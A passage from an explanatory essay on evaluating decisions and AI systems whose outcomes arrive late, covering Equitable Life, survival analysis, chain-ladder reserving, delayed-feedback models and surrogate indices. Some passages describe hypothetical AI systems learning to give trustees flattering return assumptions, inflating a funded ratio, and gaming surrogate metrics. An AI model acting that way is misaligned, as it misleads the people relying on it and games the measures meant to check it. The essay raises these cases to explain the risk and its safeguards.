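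Regulators also pressed Equitable to record a liability that year, and it recorded £1.6 billion. A reinsurance contract, under which another insurer agreed to share the cost, roughly halved this on paper. But Equitable's actuary had signed a side letter that ended the contract if claims exceeded £100 million. Regulators didn't know about the letter at the time.

In 1999 Equitable brought a test case against one of its own policyholders, partly because its lawyers advised that this would let it define the issues and choose the court. It won initially but lost on appeal. In July 2000 the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, ruled that the directors could not pay a smaller bonus to policyholders who used the guarantee. The ruling added about £1.5 billion to what the company owed. Equitable failed to find a buyer and stopped selling policies that December.

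Lord Penrose, the judge who led the official inquiry, concluded that the ruling set off the crisis but was not its only cause. According to the Treasury minister Ruth Kelly's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 2004), he thought that claims of £1.5 billion should not on their face have brought down a company with £32 billion. Equitable had weakened itself for years by paying out more in bonuses than its investments had earned. At the end of 2000, it had £25.8 billion to cover the £28.9 billion in policy values it had reported to customers. Penrose considered regulatory failures a secondary cause.

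Chris Headdon, a former head of Equitable, disagreed with Penrose's conclusions and blamed the House of Lords ruling, according to *Former Equitable chief hits out at Penrose conclusions*, an article on Politics.co.uk. The ruling explains why the crisis came in 2000, but the extra cost was less than 5% of the company's funds. Many other British mutual insurers kept reserves for such shocks, which Equitable had refused to do on principle.

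Its internal checks were weak, too. From 1991 to 1997, the chief executive was also the appointed actuary, responsible for ensuring that prices and reserves were adequate. Baranoff and O'Brien note that none of the outside directors from the early 1980s onward had relevant life insurance experience. The directors depended on the chief executive to tell them whether his own policies were safe, and Penrose found that he had not told them about the risks of the guarantees.

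### When the party that gains picks the test

Better forecasts from an AI system would not have solved these problems. CalPERS already had a useful forecast of what low returns would do, and Equitable had an actuary who foresaw trouble. In both cases, people who benefited from the optimistic answer decided which evidence counted. The same can happen when a company tests its own AI system, or when a customer chooses a system because they like its results.

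Choosing the measurement window is one way to present a system's record selectively. Using only accurate figures, a company whose system had recommended a 7% return assumption could advertise its success over the past four or ten years, while a competitor could use the past five to argue against it.

A customer can also introduce bias by shopping around. Suppose the true average return is 6%, and the trustees of the hypothetical fund ask five AI systems to estimate it. Each system is unbiased, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of one point. If the trustees adopt the highest of the five answers, they will assume about 7.2% on average. With ten systems, they will assume about 7.5%. An evaluator who tested each system separately would find no bias in any of them. (Real systems tend to make similar errors, which would reduce the effect, but trustees could also reword the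 question until they got a number they liked.)

The bias could also enter during training. A developer might reward a system for recommendations that trustees rate highly, since ratings are available immediately and investment returns take decades to observe. Trustees who welcome lower contributions may prefer optimistic assumptions, and the system could learn to supply them without anyone asking it to.

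The fund could prevent much of this by committing to the question, the systems and the test period before it sees any answers, or by leaving those choices to someone who gains nothing from a high number. Neither step would prevent honest mistakes, because a neutral reviewer who had seen the same ten good years might also expect ten more.

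## What can be learned from outcomes that have only partly arrived?

Even a neutral evaluator has to choose how to count decisions whose outcomes haven't arrived yet. Suppose an AI system approves 1,000 three-year loans, and 100 of the borrowers will eventually default, but only 20 of them in the first year. After a year, 980 borrowers haven't defaulted. A lender that counts all 980 as successes will report a success rate of 98%, but the final figure will be 90%.

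If lending keeps growing, the bias persists because most outstanding loans are always young. It also affects any model trained on the records. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) describes the same problem in advertising, where training data label future buyers as non-buyers because they haven't bought anything yet.

Dropping the unfinished loans can cause the opposite bias, making the default rate look too high. A default ends a loan early, while most good borrowers take the full three years to repay, so after one year the finished loans are mostly defaults. Waiting until every loan's three-year term has ended avoids both biases, but then the newest usable loans are three years old.

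### Survival analysis

Survival analysis uses unfinished cases without assuming how they will end. Statisticians call these cases censored. With a censored loan, a lender knows only that the borrower had not defaulted by a certain date. Suppose the lender made 1,000 three-year loans at the start of 2024, 1,000 at the start of 2025 and 2,000 at the start of 2026. At the end of 2026, it sorts the defaults by how old the loan was at default.

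| Year of the loan | Loans observed from the start of that year | Defaults during the year | Chance of default | Share with no default so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 4,000 | 80 | 2.0% | 98.0% |
| Second | 1,960 | 98 | 5.0% | 93.1% |
| Third | 931 | 28 | 3.0% | 90.3% |

All 4,000 loans count toward the first row, but only the 2024 and 2025 loans that survived their first year count toward the second. The lender multiplies the yearly chances of survival: 0.980 × 0.950 × 0.970 ≈ 0.903. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which gives a three-year default rate of 9.7%. Dividing the 206 defaults by the 4,000 loans would have given 5.2%.

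The method assumes that young loans will behave as older ones did at the same age. If the lender doubled its lending in 2026 by accepting riskier borrowers, their default rate in the second year will probably be higher than 5%. The estimate will also be wrong if loans leave the records for reasons related to risk. When the safest borrowers refinance elsewhere, those who remain default more often, and the lender will overestimate the risk of the whole group. The table also contains no information about a fourth year.

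A year without a default is only weak evidence that a loan is safe. If 10% of loans default eventually and a fifth of those defaults come in the first year, a loan that survives that year still has an 8.2% chance of defaulting. By the time four-fifths of defaults would normally have occurred, the chance for a surviving loan falls to 2.2%.

In *Delay Complexity Dimension*, Gaikwad (2026) calculates how much a learning system can gain from pending cases, those whose outcomes have not yet arrived. When both outcomes are equally common, the full record, including pending cases, carries at most about 2.5 times as much information as the share of outcomes that have arrived would suggest. With a fifth of the outcomes in, that is at most half the information in a complete record. When one outcome is rare, pending cases can add much more information, or they can mislead. Establishing some outcomes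 early also helps. If 2,000 of 10,000 outcomes have arrived, investigating 500 cases chosen at random raises the effective sample to about 2,500. Gaikwad's guarantees for learning systems assume that the learner already knows how likely each pending case is to fail, which a real lender would have to estimate.

### The chain-ladder method

Insurers have to set aside money for accidents that have happened but nobody has reported yet, and for reported claims that may grow. Actuaries call this money IBNR, for "incurred but not reported", and most often estimate it with the chain-ladder method. *From Chain-Ladder to Individual Claims Reserving* (Richman and Wüthrich, 2026) sets out the method step by step.

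The insurer arranges past payments by the year of the accident and the time since then. This invented example shows total payments so far, in millions of dollars, with projections made at the end of 2026 in italics.

| Year of accident | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 100 | 150 | 180 | 189 |
| 2024 | 110 | 170 | 204 | *214.2* |
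| 2025 | 120 | 175 | *210* | *220.5* |
| 2026 | 130 | *195* | *234* | *245.7* |

For the accidents of 2023 to 2025, total payments grew from $330 million after one year to $495 million after two, a factor of 1.5. The factor from the second year to the third is (180 + 204) / (150 + 170) = 1.2, and from the third to the fourth it is 189 / 180 = 1.05. The insurer has paid $130 million for the accidents of 2026, so it projects a total of 130 × 1.5 × 1.2 × 1.05 = $245.7 million. For the accidents of all four years, it should expect to pay another $171.4 million.

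Mack's standard statistical version assumes that accident years are independent and that each accident year's expected total is a fixed multiple of its total one year earlier, with the same multiples for every accident year. The last multiple here is estimated from a single accident year, and the method would miss any payments after the fourth year. *Joint estimation of insurance loss development factors using Bayesian hidden Markov models* (2024) warns that claims may still be growing at the last point in the data.

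Survival analysis and the chain ladder are closely related, and *A machine learning approach based on survival analysis for IBNR frequencies* (2023) shows how to turn survival rates into chain-ladder factors. In the loan example, cumulative default rates of 2.0%, 6.9% and 9.7% give factors of about 3.45 and 1.41.

A machine-learning version that predicts one year ahead can reach year four only by taking its own predictions as inputs, and these may be unlike its training data. Richman and Wüthrich give the example of a model trained on events that either happened (1) or didn't (0), which then receives a forecast of 0.46. They instead estimate factors that go directly to the final total. For the 2025 accidents above, that factor is (189 + 214.2) / (150 + 170) = 1.26, which gives the same 220.5. Lorenz and Schmidt had already proved that the direct and year-by-year methods always give the same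 result, but had dismissed the direct method as irrelevant in practice. Richman and Wüthrich think it matters now because a neural network can use it to predict the final cost of each claim from whatever the insurer knows so far.

### When the timing changes

The same arithmetic gives an early estimate of an AI system's A/E ratio. Suppose a fifth of defaults normally appear in the first year, and the loans an AI system approved have produced 30 in that time. That implies 30 / 0.2 = 150 defaults eventually. If the system predicted 100, its estimated ratio is 1.5. A count of 30 has a standard error of about √30 ≈ 5.5, or 18%, so the ratio has a standard error of about 0.27 and a 95% range of roughly 1.0 to 2.0. If the prediction were right, the lender would expect 20 defaults in the first year and would see 30 or more only about 2% of the time, so it already has good reason to worry.

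The 18% covers only chance variation in the number of defaults. The share of defaults that come in the first year, a fifth, is also an estimate, and if it has a standard error of 15%, the combined standard error is about 24%. A change in timing can cause a much larger error. If a weak economy has brought defaults forward, so that a third of them come in the first year, 30 defaults imply only 90 in the end and a ratio of 0.9. If only a tenth come in the first year, they imply 300 and a ratio of 3.0. The lender can't tell which is true from the number of first-year defaults, because it is 30 in every case.

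The AI system may change when defaults occur. Suppose that under the lender's old model, 20 borrowers defaulted in the first year and 80 later. The new system is good at spotting applicants who never intend to repay, so it cuts first-year defaults to 10, but it is no better at predicting who will lose a job in the second or third year. Because a fifth of defaults used to come in the first year, the lender multiplies 10 by five and concludes that it has cut total defaults by half, from 100 to 50. There will actually be 90, a reduction of a tenth. Repeating the projection as more defaults arrive would reveal the mistake, because the projected total would keep rising, but the lender might have expanded its lending by then.

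### What advertisers learned about delay

Online advertisers have studied delayed outcomes intensively, because a customer may click on an advertisement today and buy the product weeks later. Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, combined two models. One predicts the probability *p* that a click ever leads to a purchase. The other predicts the delay, which he assumed follows an exponential curve with an average of *m* days. The chance of seeing no purchase after *t* days is then

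(1 − p) + p × exp(−t/m)

The first term covers people who will never buy, and the second covers people who will buy later. Training fits both models together, so a recent click without a purchase counts only slightly against *p*, and an old one counts almost fully. If *p* is 20% and the average delay is five days, someone who hasn't bought after five days still has an 8.4% chance of buying, and after 15 days the chance is 1.2%.

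Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues (2021) report in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays between clicks and purchases differ between advertisers, often fit no standard curve and can change over time. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) had already replaced the exponential curve with a flexible one. Yasui and Fujita weighted training examples differently to correct for missing purchases.

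*TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026), from the video company Kuaishou, is one of the latest successors. It starts from the fact that the purchase rate seen so far equals the final rate times the share of purchases that have arrived. If 2% of clicks lead to a purchase within an hour, the final rate could be 4% with half the purchases in, or 10% with a fifth. Early results alone can't show which is right, so the system learns about delays from purchases that arrive today from older clicks. It also corrects for past traffic, since a busy day last week will produce many seven-day delays this week even if customers are no slower than before.

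On a public dataset, Chapelle's model closed 24% of the gap in prediction error between a naive model and an ideal one that learned from final outcomes without delay, while TWICE closed 90%. On the company's own data, the figures were 5% and 90%. The company also ran an eight-day live test and calculated the results only after the full 30-day purchase window had passed. Revenue rose by 1.9%, and the ratio of predicted to actual purchases moved from 0.961 to 0.990.

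Training on recent, incomplete outcomes can work better than waiting for complete ones. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that on the shopping site Taobao, only 40% of the sales value that followed a click within a week came immediately. Treating the early value as final led to severe underestimates. But a model trained continually on these partial values scored better at ranking clicks by value than one trained on the final figures after a week's delay (0.8165 against 0.8055).

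Advertisers can re-estimate every month how long outcomes take to arrive, but a mortgage lender that waits for complete outcomes must estimate this from loans made 30 years ago.

### Learning before the result is complete

Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to for two months, but waiting 60 days to judge each new show left it with nothing to go on for new releases. Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, describe a system that updates its estimate every day. (A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options while learning which is best.)

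The system represents each show by a profile of 60 numbers, the average engagement on each day after a listener discovers it. Before anyone hears a new show, the system assumes that its profile resembles those of earlier shows. It also uses the earlier shows to estimate how engagement on different days is correlated, for example how strongly listening in the first week predicts listening in the eighth. When data from a listener's first few days arrive, a statistical filter compares them with the expected profile and revises all 60 numbers, using those correlations to determine how much to change the estimates for later days. The filter also tracks how uncertain the estimate still is.

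Results from the early days are more useful the more closely they track the final result. If the correlation across shows is 0.8, even a perfect measurement of the early days removes only 64% of the variance in the final result, which cuts the typical error by 40%. If the correlation is zero, the early results don't improve the prediction, and the system might as well wait for the final result.

Zhang and colleagues fitted the filter to 200 shows from late 2021 and tested it on 200 from early 2022, using 8.77 million listening records. Its predictions were fairly accurate after ten days. In simulations based on these data, the algorithm did almost as well as one that had all 60 days of results immediately. When new shows kept replacing old ones, it lost less than half as much engagement as an algorithm that waited for complete results. But when the researchers replaced what the filter had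 learned from earlier shows with an uninformative starting point, the algorithm did about as badly as the one that waited.

Spotify then ran a two-month experiment with hundreds of millions of users. The control group's recommendations used only complete 60-day records. For recently released shows, the new method raised 60-day listening time per recommendation seen by more than 50%. Across all shows on the same part of the home page, the gain was over 10%, though slightly fewer people tried a new show. The live version used the filter but left out the algorithm's deliberate exploration of uncertain shows, so the experiment supports the filter more than the full algorithm.

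A pension fund could use the same mathematics, but nobody has complete 50-year records for hundreds of comparable funds to use in place of the 200 earlier shows. Even if such records existed, they would reflect the medicine of the 1970s.

Conditions can also change before outcomes arrive. Csaba, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning*, trained models on a stream of photos to identify where each one came from. Accuracy was 20.2% when the correct answers arrived immediately, 15.8% with a delay of ten steps and 11.7% with a delay of 100. Twelve methods that also learned from the newest photos without their answers did no better than training on the late answers alone, given equal computing power. A method that did help trained the model on the old photos with known answers that were most similar to the new ones, which can work only if similar conditions have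 occurred before.

### Outcomes that never arrive

Researchers call the missing outcomes of rejected applicants the selective labels problem, and public data from the lending platform LendingClub show how large it can be. *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses 390,644 applications from 2012. LendingClub issued 53,367 of these loans, of which 8,644 (16%) ended in default, and rejected the other 337,277. If it had funded every application, the default rate would have been somewhere between 2.2%, if none of the rejected applicants defaulted, and 88.6%, if all of them did. The repayment records alone can't narrow this range.

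Lenders often use "reject inference", which estimates the missing outcomes of rejected applicants from accepted applicants who look similar. According to *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026), Crook and Banasik tested the assumption behind this method in 2004 and found that it held only under narrow conditions. If loan officers turned people down for reasons they never recorded, such as an evasive interview, accepted applicants with the same credit score are a poor guide to how those people would have done. The recorded data can also differ between the two groups. LendingClub's loan amounts show what rejected applicants asked for, but for accepted applicants they may reflect cuts by its credit department.

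Differences between decision-makers can provide some of the missing outcomes. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses the fact that a loan applicant whom one officer rejects might have been accepted by another. If applicants are assigned to officers more or less at random, the lenient officers' loans show whether some of the applicants rejected by strict officers would have repaid. A lender that replaces all its officers with one AI model and one cutoff loses this source of evidence.

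A lender could estimate how often rejected applicants would default by approving a random sample of them. With 400 such loans and a default rate of 30%, the standard error of the estimate would be about 2.3 percentage points. The lender would probably lose money on these loans, and it would still have to wait for them to end. It would have to repeat the experiment if applicants later changed their behavior in response to the model.

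### Monitoring without outcomes

Many organizations watch for drift, meaning changes in the data since they trained a model. For example, a drift monitor can compare today's loan applicants with those in the training data and raise an alarm if incomes have fallen. It needs no repayment records, so it can detect such a change within days.

A drift monitor that sees only the inputs can't detect a change in how applicants with the same characteristics behave. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) tested this by changing the relationship between inputs and outcomes while keeping the inputs the same. Every monitoring measure showed exactly zero change in both of the areas tested. This is a mathematical limit, since the monitor gets the same data either way. In the pension example, a new heart drug could cut death rates without changing any member's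 recorded age, sex or pension, and the drift monitor would show no change.

In *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025), Tan, Shih and Yang of American Express report a method that detects such changes in simulations. It can work only when the change also affects the inputs or the model's outputs. This may often happen; for example, a recession that makes borrowers default more also changes who applies. A review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), notes that the shifts these methods detect don't always affect performance, so an alarm can be false.

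A monitor can even estimate how many defaults are coming, if it is also safe to assume that only the number of defaulters has changed and that they look the same as before. Suppose that in past data a model flagged 60% of borrowers who later defaulted and 10% of those who didn't. With a 5% default rate, it would flag 12.5% of borrowers. If it now flags 15%, the implied default rate is 10%, because 0.10 × 60% + 0.90 × 10% = 15%. If defaulters have started to look different, the estimate could be badly wrong, and no one could tell until the defaults occurred.

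### When a model retires before its outcomes arrive

If a lender replaces its AI model every six months and its loans run for three years, it will introduce six newer models before the first model's last loans end. The lender may always have almost no record for the model it is using, even though it has long records for models it has retired.

The old record is useful evidence of how borrowers behave and how long defaults take to appear, although a new model can change that timing. It is much weaker evidence of how well the new model predicts defaults. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026), a paper on learning from late outcomes, scores each outcome against the prediction of the model version in use when the case arrived.

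The new version can still make its own predictions for the old loans, using only what the lender knew when it made each loan. If nobody has trained the new version on the results, the defaults that arrive later will test it fairly on those borrowers. The lender therefore has thousands of test cases on the new version's first day, but they include only people whom an earlier version approved.

Two versions of a model can agree on most decisions and still produce very different outcomes. Suppose the old model approved 10,000 loans, of which 500 defaulted. The new model would approve 9,500 of the same loans and replace the other 500 with loans to people the old model would have rejected. If 40% of those replacements default, total defaults will rise by 35%, to about 675. The lender could not have predicted this from the old record, because it contains no repayment outcomes for people the old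 model rejected.

The results of past versions may also suggest how the next one will perform. Spotify's filter treats a new podcast as a random draw from the same population as earlier ones. A lender could treat a new version of its system the same way if ten earlier versions, all built by the same method, had ended with A/E ratios between 0.9 and 1.1. This would be much less justified if the developer had since switched to a different underlying model, retrained the system to please its users, or let it approve a new kind of loan.

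Forecasts of deaths are easier to compare across versions because a fund can check them all against the same deaths. This comparison is most useful for checking the level of death rates. If the developers have changed how the system projects mortality improvement, ten years of accurate forecasts from the previous version provide little evidence about whether the new trend is right.

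## Can short-term results stand in for long-term ones?

An early default is a small part of the outcome a lender is waiting for. Often, though, no part of the outcome arrives in time, and people have to judge a decision by a short-term substitute that statisticians call a surrogate. Doctors check whether a tumor is shrinking because it takes years to learn whether the patient will live longer. Schools look at test scores because nobody can yet measure a seven-year-old's adult earnings.

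A surrogate has to predict the long-term outcome, and a decision that improves the surrogate also has to improve the outcome by an amount that researchers can work out in advance. For example, workers who often log in to their pension accounts may well retire with more savings, but a system that gets everyone to log in more often might not increase their savings.

### The surrogate index

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine several short-term measures, or surrogates, into one prediction of the long-term outcome. Many technology companies now use the method, which needs two groups of people. In the experimental sample, researchers know who was treated and have the short-term measures, but the long-term outcome isn't known yet. In the observational sample, which is usually older, they have both the short-term measures and the long-term outcome but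 don't know who was treated.

Researchers use the observational sample to predict the long-term outcome *Y* from the short-term measures *S* and background characteristics *X*, such as age and past income. The prediction is the surrogate index:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

They then calculate the index for everyone in the experiment. If a coin toss decided who got the treatment, the estimated long-term effect is

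(average index of treated people) − (average index of untreated people)

Suppose an employer tests an AI system that advises workers on retirement saving, and wants to know how the advice will change their savings in 20 years. In older records, each extra percentage point of salary that a worker contributed in the first year was associated with an extra 0.08 years' salary in savings 20 years later. Workers who made no early withdrawal in that year ended up with 0.4 years' salary more than those who did. In the experiment, the AI system raises contributions by 2 percentage points and cuts the share of workers who withdraw early by 10 percentage points. The predicted effect is 2 × 0.08 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.2 years' salary, which the employer can calculate after one year.

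The estimate is correct under three assumptions. In the table, *W* is whether a person was treated, *P* is which sample the person is in, and ⊥ means "is independent of". Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a person would have with and without the treatment, and S(1) and S(0) are the corresponding short-term measures.

| Assumption | In words | In symbols | What a test requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
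| Unconfoundedness | Among people with the same background, treatment is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it | W ⊥ Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1), given X, in the experiment | No test needed if assignment is random |
| Surrogacy | Once the short-term measures and background are known, treatment says nothing more about the long-term outcome | W ⊥ Y, given S and X, in the experiment | Treatment, short-term measures and long-term outcome for the same people |
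| Comparability | The same short-term measures and background lead to the same long-term outcomes in both samples | P ⊥ Y, given S and X | Long-term outcomes in both samples |

An organization that needs the method has no long-term outcomes from its experiment, so it can't test surrogacy or comparability. Athey and colleagues prove that no pattern in the two samples could contradict these assumptions. Evidence about them has to come from other experiments that ran long enough to measure long-term outcomes.

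### Recovering a nine-year result from 18 months of data

GAIN was a California program from the 1980s that helped welfare recipients find work. In a randomized trial in Riverside County, researchers put 4,405 people in the program, kept 1,040 out, and followed both groups for nine years. Athey and colleagues later tested whether they could recover the trial's long-term result from early data on employment, earnings and welfare payments. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and built a surrogate index from 13,725 people in Alameda, Los Angeles and San Diego, ignoring who had been treated there.

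The true effect was a rise of 6.4 percentage points in the share of people employed, averaged over 36 quarters, with a standard error of 1.2 points. All figures in the table are in percentage points.

| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far | Estimate from the index | Standard error of the index estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 0.6 |
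| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 | 0.7 |

The program's benefits faded over time, so the average effect over the first six quarters was nearly twice the average over nine years. The index corrected for this, and its estimate was within 0.3 points of the nine-year average. It did almost as well for earnings, predicting a gain of $239 a quarter when the true gain was $249. The paper's abstract reports a 35% reduction in the standard error, but in the employment results it fell by about half, from 1.2 points to 0.6.

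The extra precision comes from replacing each person's actual outcome with a prediction, which removes the effect of luck in later years. This helps only if the assumptions hold. With one quarter of data, the index had its smallest standard error but its worst estimate, with a 95% range of about 0.5 to 1.7 points, far from the true value. When short-term measures predict little of the outcome, the predictions vary less, so a poor index can appear more precise than a good one.

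Predicting the nine-year outcome from 18 months of data was an easier test than it sounds, because that outcome is an average that includes the six quarters used to predict it. Six quarters also looks like the right amount of data only in hindsight. Without the long-term results, someone might have stopped at three quarters and concluded that the program was a third less effective than it was.

Because the long-term results existed, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy failed badly with one quarter of data but passed with six, while comparability failed even with six. Over the nine years, employment in Riverside was about 1.1 points lower than elsewhere among people with the same early record, a gap three times its standard error. The estimate was still accurate, probably because a shift that affects treated and untreated people equally cancels out when researchers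 subtract one group's average from the other's.

Without assuming surrogacy, the researchers could have concluded only that the effect was between −18.6 and 12.4 points. Without assuming comparability, the range was −7.6 to 19.4 points. Both ranges include zero, so the early data alone couldn't have shown whether the program helped or hurt.

### The record elsewhere

In a test on nine long-running development economics trials of programs such as cash grants and deworming, the surrogate index underestimated benefits by about 0.05 standard deviations on average, so an effect of 0.2, which psychologists often call small, would look like 0.15. Its standard errors were about half those from the actual long-term outcomes. The researchers suggest that the short-term surveys missed some of the ways the programs helped and that the prediction models added some bias.

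Noisy measurement also pulls estimates toward zero, as Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, show. Suppose *k* short-term measures all reflect one underlying quantity, such as a customer's satisfaction, whose variance is σ². Each measure adds its own independent noise with variance ν². The index then captures a fraction

kσ² / (kσ² + ν²)

of the true effect. If the noise is as large as the signal, one measure captures half the effect, three capture 75%, and nine capture 90%. Adding measures helps less if they all share the same noise.

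Companies usually care more about whether to launch a change than about the exact size of its effect. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared the two-week and two-month conclusions of 200 Netflix experiments, which tested 1,098 variants of the company's recommendation algorithms. The two sets of conclusions agreed about 95% of the time.

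That figure makes the index look more reliable than it is. Most of the variants had no statistically significant effect, so a rule of never launching anything would also have agreed with the two-month results most of the time. (The paper reports that 79% of the two-month results and 86.5% of the index results were not significant. Those shares would allow at most 92.5% agreement, so at least one of the reported figures must be wrong.) The successes are more informative. Of the changes Netflix would have launched because of the index, 79% also passed at two months, but it would have missed 35% of all the changes that passed at two months.

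Zhang and colleagues argue that the misses are acceptable because running about 53% more two-week experiments would make up for them. They also found no case in which Netflix would have launched a change that proved significantly harmful at two months. But the two-month outcome was an average over all 63 days, including the 14 days used for the index, which accounted for 22% of it.

Effects can also keep growing long after an ordinary experiment would have ended. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial at the music service Pandora with almost 35 million listeners. For 21 months, nine randomly chosen groups heard different numbers of ads. Listeners were three times as sensitive to ads as a month-long experiment would have suggested. *Personalized Versioning* (Goli, Reiley and Zhang, 2023) describes a later 18-month experiment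 in which the effect on listening took more than a year to settle.

The researchers also checked what Pandora would have concluded without randomizing. Ordinary statistical methods, including some designed to correct for differences between listeners, often gave biased estimates, sometimes with the wrong sign. By these methods, more ads appeared to reduce paid subscriptions, when more ads actually led more people to pay for the ad-free version. Advertisers choose whom to reach, so how many ads people hear depends partly on who they are. A surrogate index also relies on observational data to link early measures to later outcomes, so the same kind of bias can distort it, although the Pandora study didn't test one.

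### When the short-term result has the wrong sign

The most dangerous error is to adopt something that helps at first and does harm later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, August 2026) summarizes a workshop on such problems with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought that these reversals were rare, and that published accounts exaggerate them because they make better stories. In 2012, Microsoft researchers reported that they couldn't find any experiment in which a significant result became significant in the opposite direction.

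The size of an effect is more likely to change over time than its sign. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, daily use rose by 7% at first, but the long-run gain was 2.5%. Participants said that the early value of the long-term measure is often hard to beat as a surrogate. But they mostly judged a surrogate by whether it led to the same decisions as the long-term result, which is easier than getting the size right. In the California trial, the early value was off by almost a factor of two.

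The participants named three areas where reversals are more common:

- **Content quality.** YouTube lowered the ranking of videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.
- **Aggressive monetization.** A game that pushes its players to spend more can raise revenue now and lose the players later.
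- **Pricing.** Airbnb found that short and long experiments on prices could disagree in sign because of the time between booking and staying.

Facebook tested the effect of content quality by randomly choosing a group of users and removing some of the quality rules from the formula that ranked their posts. The rules that mattered most had reduced clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show ads. After one month, these users were more active than other users by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active. A company that relied on the one-month result would have scrapped rules that increased activity in the long term.

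It is hard to estimate from these cases how often reversals happen. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Companies also tend to stop experiments early when the effects are very large, whether good or bad, so the experiments that run for a long time are not typical. Even if reversals are rare among ordinary product changes, they may be common among the most important ones.

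### The surrogate paradox

Statisticians call it the surrogate paradox when a treatment improves the surrogate but worsens the outcome. In the savings example, the AI adviser gets workers to contribute more and withdraw less. The employer measures both changes correctly, and the index predicts a gain of 0.2 years' salary. But some of the workers now borrow on credit cards to cover their bills, and the employer has no data on their debts. If the debts cost the average worker 0.3 years' salary over 20 years, the true effect is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 years' salary.

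Athey and colleagues derive limits on the index's error in a case like this. If the other two assumptions hold, and treated and untreated people with the same short-term measures differ by at most *c* in their average long-term outcome, the true effect is within *c* of the estimate. If the employer allows for an unmeasured effect of up to 0.3 in either direction, the estimate of 0.2 becomes a range from −0.1 to 0.5. Because *c* can't be estimated from the data, someone has to judge what the system might be doing that nobody has measured.

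The paradox can occur even if the treatment affects the long-term outcome only through the surrogate. In *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates*, Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023) describe a streaming service whose new feature appeals to viewers who would never have canceled and slightly annoys those who might. Suppose 80% of viewers are loyal and watch ten minutes more a day, while the other 20% watch five minutes less. Average viewing rises by seven minutes. But the loyal viewers would have stayed anyway, and if the others become 2 percentage points more likely to cancel, the service loses an extra 0.4% of its subscribers. An index based on average viewing would predict that the feature reduces cancellations.

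The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a famous medical example of a short-term result that misled doctors. Heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. CAST tested whether the drugs saved lives. It randomized only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the short-term result was good in every patient. In 1989 the organizers stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because patients taking them were dying at more than twice the rate of those on a placebo. The drugs could trigger other, fatal disturbances of the heart's rhythm.

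Before CAST, doctors had a plausible mechanism, a strong correlation and a drug that clearly changed the surrogate, but no trial with deaths as the outcome.

### What happens when a system optimizes its surrogate

A surrogate that has worked for years can fail once people or AI systems start trying to raise it. One workshop participant gave an example that Sigerson and colleagues call "metric gaming". Suppose that 60% of users who open an app on day 7 are still active on day 60, compared with 20% of those who don't. If opening the app caused this difference, getting another 10% of users to open it on day 7 would add 4 points to activity on day 60. A team can easily do that by sending everyone a notification on day 7. But many users would then open the app because of the notification, rather than because they like it as earlier users did, so activity on day 60 may not rise by the predicted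 4 points.

The old data were accurate, but they described users whom nobody had pushed to return on that day. The data stopped applying when the company changed why users returned. Athey and colleagues describe the same problem with clickbait. Clicks on informative ads may predict purchases well, but an advertiser who learns to maximize clicks will write headlines that attract people with no interest in the product.

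Selection alone can produce much of this effect, even if nobody tries to game the index. Suppose an AI system tries many changes and keeps the one that raises the index most. Each change affects the index partly through its effect on the long-term outcome and partly through side effects that don't last. If the two parts are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal spread, on average only half of the chosen change's apparent gain is real. If the standard deviation of the side effects is three times as large as that of the real effects, only a tenth is real. A product team that makes small, familiar changes may see few such side effects, but an AI system that searches thousands of unusual changes will probably find many more.

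Suppose a pension fund rewarded an AI system for improving its funded ratio, which is assets divided by the recorded value of promised benefits. In the earlier example of a $10,000 payment due in 20 years, a fund with $2,584 is 69% funded if it discounts at 5% and fully funded if it discounts at 7%. The system could quickly raise the ratio by 31 percentage points by recommending a higher return assumption, without adding any money to the fund.

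Adding measures makes gaming harder. An advertiser who counts time spent on the website as well as clicks will notice that clickbait visitors leave at once. But a system trained on both measures may learn to game both. It helps to keep some measures out of training and use them only as a check. In the savings example, the employer could survey a random sample of workers about their debts and keep the answers out of the system's training. If debts rose along with contributions, the employer would learn of the problem within a year or two.

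### Why some experiments have to be long

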